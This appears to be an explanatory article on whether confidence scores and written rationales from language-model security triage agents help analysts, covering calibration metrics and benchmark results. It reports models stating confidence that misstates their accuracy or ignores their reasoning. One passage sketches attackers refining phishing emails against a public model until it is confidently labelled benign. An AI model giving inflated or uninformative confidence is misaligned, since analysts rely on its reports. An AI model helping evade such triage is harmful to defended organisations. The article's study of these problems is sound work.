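# Confidence scores and written rationales in language-model security verdicts

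## What an AI triage verdict shows an analyst, and what calibration means

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems, reviews alerts and responds to attacks. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and triage means separating them from real attacks. Several large vendors now sell language models that do this. The model gives each alert a verdict, usually "malicious" or "benign", with a fluent written justification and often a confidence score. An analyst who has no time to repeat the investigation has little else to go on. It is an open question whether the justifications and scores help analysts tell right verdicts from wrong ones, or make analysts more likely to accept any verdict, right or wrong.

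### From alert to closed or escalated case

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides SOC work into detection, analysis and response. Firewalls, intrusion detection systems and other sensors generate alerts, and a security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects them in one place with the surrounding logs. Analysis begins with triage. Tier-1 analysts, often the most junior, do most of the triage, closing alerts they judge harmless and escalating the rest to tier 2 for deeper investigation.

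In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and building an agent to triage its tickets. The agent is a language model that can call tools, read the results and decide what to look up next. In November 2025 the SOC received an alert about an internal machine exchanging encrypted traffic with an outside address. The traffic matched the signature of a backdoor that communicates with a command-and-control server, the computer an attacker uses to control infected machines.

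The agent pulled the network logs for the two addresses. It then looked up the destination on VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many scanning engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the IP address. With further queries, the agent traced the organization's public address to an internal one, then to a Windows device and its owner. It reported that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. A tier-1 analyst who agrees with such a report escalates the case. If the traffic had been harmless, the tier-1 analyst would have closed the ticket with a note.

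In another ticket from the same SOC, an alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent took the signature match and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, called the alert malicious, and recommended isolating the host. The analyst then asked it to look at the traffic itself. The request turned out to be for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The system prompt in the paper's appendix tells the agent to inspect payloads and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal, but it is unclear from the paper whether that instruction was already there when the agent made the mistake. The agent's reports all have the same structure, with a verdict, reasoning, evidence and recommendations, so the analyst could not tell from the form of this one that it was mistaken.

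Reported times for an analyst's manual check range from 9 minutes to about an hour, and even the shortest is too long for analysts to check everything. The eight tickets that Banstola and colleagues timed took between 9 and 18 minutes each by hand. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's figure of half an hour for a typical manual analysis. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) give a figure of about an hour in a SOC that processes nearly a million events a quarter.

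### What the analyst sees

An analyst can see up to four things from the model. The triage verdict is the model's decision. Stated confidence is the numerical probability the model gives that its verdict is right. Verbal certainty is how sure the wording sounds, as in "clearly benign" or "possibly malicious". The rationale is the written justification for the verdict.

Google's agent displays most of this. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the panel for each investigation opens with a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level, and a summary of how the model reached its conclusion, and a timeline shows the intermediate steps. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page defines a confidence score from 1 to 100 and a separate field for the level. It is not clear that analysts should read the score as a percentage. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead* describes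 it as quantifying the certainty of the outcome "based on the available corroborating evidence". That description does not commit Google to being right on 90% of the verdicts scored 90.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, by contrast, gives the analyst a verdict, a natural-language explanation and a graph of the agent's decision steps. The documentation mentions no confidence figure, so the analyst must infer how certain the verdict is from the wording.

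Wording can convey much of the confidence in a verdict. In the command-and-control case above, the university's agent described the domain in its report as a "confirmed" malicious host because 17 of 95 engines had flagged it, and a few lines later described the machine as "likely compromised". These words suggest two different degrees of certainty, and the reader can't check either against a track record.

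The rationale also differs from the timeline or activity log beside it. A log of tool calls records which queries the software ran. The rationale is text the model wrote, and it may match the log only loosely.

In some setups, the confidence rating determines whether a person reviews the alert. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives an example workflow that closes an alert if the agent judges it a false positive with high confidence, but sends it to an analyst if the confidence in that verdict is low or medium. Microsoft's agent resolves every alert it judges to be a false positive and leaves only the true positives open. CrowdStrike's agent returns a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation, and each security team decides what to escalate, close or route elsewhere.

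### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a common prompt that asks the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. This works with any model. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in the procedure ties the number to how often the model has been right before.

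Developers can instead read the confidence figure from token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the verdict is a single word, the probability the model gave that word can serve as its confidence. For longer answers, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that the method adds almost no overhead but may be less reliable for recent reasoning models.

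Khanna and colleagues' model reasons in writing before it gives a label, and the reasoning ends with something like "the detection is malicious". The label "malicious" is then nearly certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound, so its token probability measures only agreement with the preceding text, not doubt about the alert. The preceding text can strongly affect token probabilities even without a long chain of reasoning. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, and the average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Token probabilities can also be unavailable. In a developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of OpenAI's interface posted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them.

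A third approach is to run the model several times and measure how often its answers match. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the score is 0.6 if the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples. The same paper cites earlier work in which such scores were often better calibrated than the numbers models state when asked. This takes a lot of computation in triage, because each sample from an agent is a complete investigation. Google's agent averages 60 seconds per alert and can run for 20 minutes, and ten samples would multiply that computation by ten. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also notes that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. An agent that reads the signature, checks VirusTotal and skips the payload on every run would have called the image file an attack in all ten samples.

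Khanna and colleagues needed a usable confidence score for a model that reasons, so they trained a separate model, the calibrator, to supply one. It reads the alert, the reasoning and the label, then outputs a single token, "correct" or "incorrect", whose probability becomes the confidence score. The training was necessary because an untrained version gave almost every verdict a score close to 0.73, so no cut-off could pick out the verdicts that were safe to rely on.

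### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the verdicts it gives at 90%, about 90% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

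Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives twenty verdicts at three levels of confidence.

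| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Weighted gap | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.25 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% | ECE = 0.10 | Brier = 3.90 / 20 = 0.195 |

Discrimination is a different property. It is how well the confidence figure separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

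$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The table has 14 right verdicts and 6 wrong ones, which makes 84 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 44 pairs, and the two tie in 26. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (44 + 13) / 84, or about 0.68. Perfect separation would give 1, and random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

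If the model instead gave all twenty verdicts a confidence of 70%, ECE would drop from 0.10 to zero, because 70% of the verdicts are right. AUROC would drop to 0.5, because a constant score cannot separate right verdicts from wrong ones. ECE would therefore improve even though the scores no longer helped an analyst decide which verdicts to recheck. The Brier score would worsen only slightly, from 0.195 to 0.21.

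Agents make calibration harder because their verdicts depend on a chain of steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration at each step does not imply calibration for the whole run. For example, if an agent takes five steps and each is right 95% of the time, all five will be right in 77% of runs when errors are independent, but in 95% of runs when errors always occur together. Each step's confidence score would be the same in both cases, and equally accurate.

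### One thousand alerts, twenty attacks

Because attacks are rare among alerts, a model can easily be well calibrated without any skill at detecting them. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, 20 of them attacks, and a model calls every alert benign with 98% confidence. The model misses every attack, but it is right 980 times, or exactly 98%, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.0196, much better than the 0.195 in the table above.

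A second model also calls every alert benign, but at two levels of confidence. It gives 800 alerts a confidence of 99.75%, and 2 of these are attacks. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 91%, and 18 of these are attacks. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and its verdicts are just as useless taken at face value. But its confidence scores are useful, because an analyst who reviews only the 200 less certain alerts finds 18 of the 20 attacks. AUROC is 0.86 for this model, compared with 0.5 for the first. The Brier score barely changes, from 0.0196 to 0.0184, because the squared error comes overwhelmingly from the 20 attacks, and both models call all of them benign.

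A low ECE or Brier score on security alerts means little unless the reader also knows what share of the test set was attacks and what ECE or Brier score would have resulted from giving every alert the same confidence.

### When a benign verdict is worth checking

How good must the separation be? Let $p$ be the probability that a benign verdict is right, and assume for simplicity that a check always finds the error if there is one. Leaving the verdict alone has an expected cost of $(1-p)$ times the cost of a missed attack. Checking it costs one check. The analyst should therefore check when

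$$(1 - p) \times \text{cost of a miss} > \text{cost of a check}$$

Suppose a miss does as much harm as losing the time for 500 checks. At an hour per check, that is roughly three months of one analyst's work, and a serious intrusion could easily do more. The threshold for checking a verdict is then a 1/500, or 0.2%, chance of error. A verdict at 99.7% confidence is worth checking because the expected loss from leaving it is 1.5 checks, but at 99.9% the expected loss is half a check, less than the check itself would take. A confidence score is useful in this SOC only if it is accurate enough to separate those two cases.

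Few scores look fit for that. A scale of low, medium and high is too coarse to show the distinction, and both figures round to 100 in whole percentages. The model that sorted its alerts into two groups also fails. Even its more confident group, at 99.75%, has an error rate of 0.25%, so under the rule the analyst has to check all 1,000 alerts and the score saves no work.

Proving that a score meets the standard also takes a lot of work. On average, 1,000 verdicts will contain three errors at 99.7% accuracy and one at 99.9%, but about a fifth of the time a batch at 99.7% will by chance contain one error or none. Even this weak test requires someone to review all 1,000 verdicts by hand, which at an hour each is about half a year's work for one person.

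Actual SOCs seem to apply a looser standard. The analysts who advised Khanna and colleagues were comfortable closing alerts automatically once 98% of the benign verdicts in a group were right. By the rule above, closing such a group unread is better than reading it only if a miss does less harm than losing the time needed for 50 checks. That may be reasonable for some endpoint alerts, since the security software has sometimes already stopped the suspicious process. The looser standard may also reflect a shortage of analyst time. When a team has more alerts than it can read, time spent on one check is time taken from another alert, so each check has to count for more in the comparison. On later data, however, the precision of the system's high-confidence benign verdicts fell to 90.8%, which lowers the limit from 50 checks to about 11.

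The threshold rises further if checks can miss errors. A check that finds only half of the errors is worth half as much, so the threshold doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. The same rule applies to malicious verdicts if we replace the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm, such as taking a working web server offline over an image file.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Vendors tend to speak of trust. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* promises a rationale that analysts can "read, evaluate, and trust". Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. It differs from reliance, which is the behavior of acting on the model's verdict. An analyst with 200 alerts waiting may think poorly of the model and still close a ticket based on its verdict.

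Overreliance is accepting a wrong verdict, as the analyst in the SQL injection case would have done by isolating the host as the agent advised. Underreliance is rejecting a right one, for instance by dismissing the command-and-control report and closing the ticket. An experiment has to include both right and wrong verdicts to measure the two, which is why Bono (2025) planted wrong verdicts among the right ones in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a Microsoft study. An overall agreement rate does not separate the two errors. An analyst who accepts every verdict from a model that is right 98% of the time is 98% accurate and never underrelies, but overrelies on every wrong verdict.

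Analysts, like confidence scores, have discrimination, which here is the margin by which they accept right verdicts more often than wrong ones. In a hypothetical case, they accept 80% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones without a rationale, and 95% and 55% with one. Underreliance falls and overreliance rises by 15 percentage points each, but the margin is still 40 points, so the analysts are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If they check every verdict they reject, then across the 1,000 benign verdicts with 20 attacks among them, the rationale leads to 150 fewer checks. Of these, 147 would have been on harmless alerts and 3 on attacks that are now missed. If one missed attack is as bad for the SOC as 500 extra checks, those 3 are as bad as 1,500.

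## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy in general tests

Most of what researchers know about stated confidence comes from tests outside security, such as exam questions, puzzles and research problems. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) concluded that language models mostly know what they know. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were right, and could learn to predict whether they knew an answer before seeing the options. Tian and colleagues (2023) studied models after post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model toward responses that people prefer. According to *DirEAG* (2026), they found that the confidence such a model states can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the confidence models stated was mostly too high.

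Tian's result depends on the test. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) used multiple-choice questions in several languages and found that token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst, behind even hedged wording. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated numbers and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated numbers were worse in African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429.

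### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Some describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, which someone then turns over. Others are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a wrong option. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest are unknowable without having been there, like the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The questions are private, to keep them out of training data. Each model answered the full set three times and gave, with every answer, a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right.

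The benchmark uses the Brier score because a model cannot improve its expected score by misstating its chances. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. With four options, a random guesser who honestly says 25% therefore scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and this is the benchmark's random baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and five of the 15 models were worse than the baseline. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

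Even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than the baseline. A model that is right 67% of the time and gives 67% as its confidence on every question scores 0.22, which is worse than the honest guesser. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison, the score a model would have got by giving its own overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. The last column below shows that score for five of the models.

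| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. On the Brier score alone that is a thin result, because Opus 4.6 wins only beyond the third decimal place and both scores vary more than that from run to run. The constant-confidence column makes a better case. Opus 4.6's confidence figures cut its score by 44%, while Gemini's cut it by 28%, so Gemini owes more of its good score to simply being right. Gemini 2.5 Pro might as well have said 69% every time. Opus 4.1, on the other hand, falls below the random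 baseline even though its figures carry real information.

Some of that information may only reflect the type of question. A model that gives 25% confidence for every kiosk question and 95% for every calculation will do well here even if its scores don't show which calculations it got wrong. An analyst with a queue of similar alerts needs scores that separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones within a single type, which is harder.

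### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, where they did well, but they tended to be overconfident on the harder LSAT logic puzzles, where average accuracy was 58.6%.

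The researchers built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the questions, because trivia and logic puzzles also differ in other ways. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The actual probability is calculated from US government life tables. On average, the models stated a probability of 34.2% for the one-year range, when the actual figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when it was 92.0%.

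Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Any confidence score that follows accuracy only loosely will show the same pattern, so vanity isn't needed to explain it.

Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, they were only slightly more accurate than the six chat models, at 54.2% against 52.8%. The highest possible accuracy was 56.8%. But the reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, compared with 66.5% for the chat models, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

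The two groups also differ in size and age, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. ConfidenceBench has a cleaner comparison because it ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then stayed about the same at high effort (0.121). LifeEval also suits reasoning models unusually well. The range in each question shows how hard the question is, which security alerts don't indicate, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

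Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE of all 11 models on LifeEval, at 0.025, but the second highest of 15 on ConfidenceBench, at 0.198. Anyone who quotes a model's calibration figure therefore needs to name the test.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Xiong's finding that models overstate their confidence no longer holds in general. Several recent models understate it on tasks they do well. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents used four decades of satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 90% confidence on questions it could answer by computing from the records, and was right on 94.5% of them. On questions that needed a map, it averaged 84% confidence and was right on 88.6%. Even when it stated less than 70% confidence, it was right about four times in five. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6 Luna,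 which stated about 92% confidence on specialist exam questions and answered 97.7% correctly.

Claude models also show a shift from overconfidence to underconfidence. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 overestimated its score by 20 percentage points on average, while Opus 5 mostly underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 identify who wrote anonymous texts. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Discarding every answer with a stated confidence below 50% would have thrown out many correct ones.

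Models of the same generation can be very overconfident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers dropped 13 in an audit, the model's average forecast on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by forecasting 50% every time and 0.093 by forecasting 10.3%.

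The forecasts still helped rank the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% included 4 of the 9 successes. The design partly explains the size of the gap, because a model that picks problems it expects to solve will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The forecasts were also made before any work began, so they differ from confidence in a finished answer. Such forecasts tend to be too high. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances on command-line tasks, by 13 to 41 points.

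The confidence stated for finished answers can also be misleading. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave 93.2% of its answers on one set of medical questions a probability of at least 90%. The answers it rated at 80% to 90% were right only 41.1% of the time. Those ratings would have misled a reader who took them literally, but a rating below 90% was a useful warning to someone who knew the model's habits. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on difficult questions with images and found that all were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 59.6 points for the worst-calibrated model.

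### Why the figures miss

Researchers most often attribute poor calibration to post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because reward models, which score responses during that training, give confident ones higher scores. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues finding that fine-tuning a model to reproduce example answers tends to leave its confidence calibrated, while training it to maximize a reward makes it overconfident. This is plausible. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a wrong answer scores the same at 99% confidence as at 60%, so the training doesn't discourage overconfidence. If the grader also gives higher scores to answers that sound confident, stated confidence will rise.

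But the case is stronger for token probabilities than for stated numbers. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, worsened the calibration of internal confidence measures but improved the calibration of stated confidence. The GPT-6 models' underconfidence is also hard to explain if post-training only raises confidence.

Stated figures also cluster on round numbers. On LifeEval, the chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers and the reasoning models in 61.1%. Whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 100 would be multiples of 5 about 21% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to models imitating people, who round in the same way. Rounding to the nearest 5 moves a figure by at most 2.5 points, so it can't account for the chat models' ECE of 15 points. It does more harm to discrimination, because nobody can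 rank two verdicts that share a figure. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, and the grader marked 17% of them wrong.

A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. Seo and colleagues, cited in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), attribute part of the overconfidence to confidence figures that don't depend on the answer the model has just given. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests the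 link most directly, in models that work with images and text. Stated confidence changed little when the researchers replaced or deleted parts of a model's reasoning, or left in passages where the model contradicted itself.

### Training for better confidence

One remedy is to train on probabilities instead of right answers alone. An ordinary label assigns 100% to the right option even when the question is close, while a better-calibrated model's probabilities reflect the uncertainty. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested this on a small legal model that picks which of several holdings, or legal rulings, fits a case. Trained on right answers alone, the model had an accuracy of 75.7% and a calibration error of 0.043. Adding the probabilities of a second model, Jev, to the training objective cut the error by about half, to 0.022, and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The legal model computes its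 confidence directly instead of writing it as text, so it is closer to the separate calibrator that Khanna and colleagues built than to a chatbot stating a number.

*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that moves reasoning models' confidence toward their measured accuracy. The method consistently lowered the Brier score across the reported benchmarks without simply reducing every confidence score.

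A model's calibration scores can improve after training without the model getting better at noticing its own mistakes. It can learn that it is right about 80% of the time on a certain kind of question and state 80% confidence every time, like the triage model that called all 1,000 alerts benign with 98% confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* reports that some methods that excelled on conventional calibration measures scored near zero or below on whether confidence responded to good and bad reasoning.

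### Rare attacks, missing logs and an adversary

Calibration transfers poorly from one dataset to another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. On one type of error, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

A change in how common attacks are is enough to make a calibrated model miscalibrated. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the alerts are attacks, so its verdicts at 95% confidence are right 19 times for every time they are wrong. The model is then used in a SOC with 20 attacks per 1,000 alerts, where harmless alerts outnumber attacks 49 to 1 but alerts of each kind otherwise look the same as in the test. A benign verdict at 95% confidence is now right 99.9% of the time (odds of 19 × 49 to 1), while a malicious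 verdict at 95% is right only 28% of the time (odds of 19 to 49).

Benchmarks also usually supply everything a model needs to answer, whereas a SOC may never have collected the log that would settle a case. The pilot study in *Commit or Abstain?* tested a similar situation by removing the correct holding from some questions and allowing the model to abstain. GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding in 60% of those questions, with an average confidence of 91% in these wrong picks. Abstaining when confidence was below 90% removed many of the errors, but finding a cut-off that works requires labeled examples.

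The problem is milder when the evidence exists but is hard to find. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the accuracy of answers Claude Fable 5 gave with at least 90% confidence fell from 94.8% to 88.9%, while its average confidence in them fell by only one point. The grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their phrasing, so the true accuracy may be higher.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) comes closest among these tests to simulating an adversary, because contributors had to submit questions that several leading models failed. As of August 2025, calibration errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34 to 89 points, and the most accurate model, with 25% accuracy, had an error of 50 points. Selecting questions this way makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. An attacker can select phishing emails in the same way, by trying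 versions on a publicly available model until it labels one benign with high confidence, then sending that version. A calibration test on last month's alerts contains no emails chosen this way unless someone was already attacking the model.

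## How well confidence matches accuracy on security tasks

Most measurements of model confidence in security come from tasks related to triage, such as reading threat reports or judging whether generated code is safe. Two studies from 2026 tested language models on alerts themselves. The confidence figures were mostly too high, but many still helped sort better answers from worse ones.

### Facts from threat reports

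A threat-intelligence report describes an attack campaign, including which group carried it out, when it began, how the group got in and which software vulnerabilities it exploited. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extract these facts from 350 reports averaging about 3,000 words. Earlier studies had found precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) of 83% to 89%, but they tested models on single sentences or short paragraphs.

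With only instructions in the prompt, the three models named the attack group with 87% to 89% precision. They found 87% to 90% of the exploited vulnerabilities, but about 30% of the vulnerabilities they listed were wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the results for vulnerabilities but worsened them for group names. Fine-tuning mostly lowered the scores, although it raised Gemini's precision on attack vectors (the ways attackers get into a system) from 68% to 89%.

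Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent, but their evidence for extraction is weak. They ran each prompt ten times at the most deterministic settings, and the range they computed for the average extraction score was never wider than two points. It reached six points when the models had to recall facts about a group from memory. A stable average can still hide changes in individual answers, because two runs with the same precision can identify different vulnerabilities for a security team to patch.

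Token probabilities were available only for GPT-4o, so the calibration figures cover only that model. The researchers calculated the confidence for each item by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, rather than using confidence stated by the model. The last column below again gives the score if every item had the same confidence, here GPT-4o's overall precision. This assumes that the precision and calibration figures cover the same extractions.

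| Item | Precision | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 72% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Attack group | 87% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Vulnerability | 67% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Attack vector | 53% | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

GPT-4o's confidence scores did worse than a constant score would have on all four items. Mezzi and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, but neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether confidence was too high or too low. Overconfidence can't fully explain the result for group names, because at 87% precision average confidence can be at most 13 points too high, and the ECE was 16 points. Some scores may have been too low because multiplying token probabilities lowers the confidence for long names. Four tokens at 95% each, for example, come to 81%. In the attack-vector row, the ECE and Brier score probably come from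 different ways of scoring answers. When answers are simply right or wrong, an ECE of 0.13 allows a Brier score of about 0.35 at most, and the reported score is higher.

The clearest case of overconfidence was a fine-tuned GPT-4o asked to name from memory the vulnerabilities a group had exploited. It named almost none of them (recall 0.00), and its Brier score was 0.98, close to the worst possible.

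### Consistency, ranking and calibration

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested newer models on the same public collection of reports. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash were cheap models, and GPT-6.1 Sol served as a stronger comparison. The study separates three properties that are easy to confuse. Output consistency is how often a model repeats an answer, which Qian measured by sampling five answers per passage. Ranking benefit is how much more precise the highest-scoring answers are than the full set. Probabilistic calibration is calibration in the usual sense, measured here by ECE.

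The models' stated confidence was very badly calibrated. The cheap models' average confidence was mostly above 80%, but they got only 5% to 32% of items right, and their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. GPT-6.1 Sol did no better, with ECEs of 0.63 to 0.94, although it had been slightly underconfident about satellite records in *EarthRecord*.

Much of the gap comes from the answer key, which lists only the main vulnerabilities of each campaign, at most two per report. GLM-5.3-Flash listed 15 on average. Nearly all the vulnerabilities that counted as wrong appeared in the report. Qian had two other language models label a sample of the answers and extrapolated the results to all the errors. By that estimate, about 66% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from another campaign. Another 20% were relevant but missing from the key, and only about 1% had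 no support in the text.

A stated confidence of 95% was therefore about right for whether the report mentions a vulnerability, but far too high for whether that vulnerability belongs to this campaign. An analyst who sees "95%" can't tell which of the two it refers to.

Confidence was more reliable for ranking items. Qian required in advance that precision on the top 30% of items be at least 10 percentage points higher than on the full set. The table gives the gain in precision, in percentage points, on the test reports.

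| Item | Model | Ranked by stated confidence | Ranked by repetition across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack group | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.2 | 17.9 |
| Attack group | GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.9 | 22.5 |
| Vulnerability | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| Vulnerability | GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Attack technique | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.6 | 15.3 |
| Attack technique | GLM-5.3-Flash | 7.6 | 15.7 |

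Repetition met the standard in all six cases, and stated confidence met it in two. For DeepSeek, stated confidence gave no information about correctness beyond how often the report named the item. Repetition was also much better calibrated than stated confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.21 on vulnerabilities.

A better ranking can still have mostly wrong items at the top. Precision on vulnerabilities rose from about 6% to just under 20%, so at least four in five of the top items were wrong. For group names, 11 of the first 13 items in the ranking were errors.

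### Confidence in generated code

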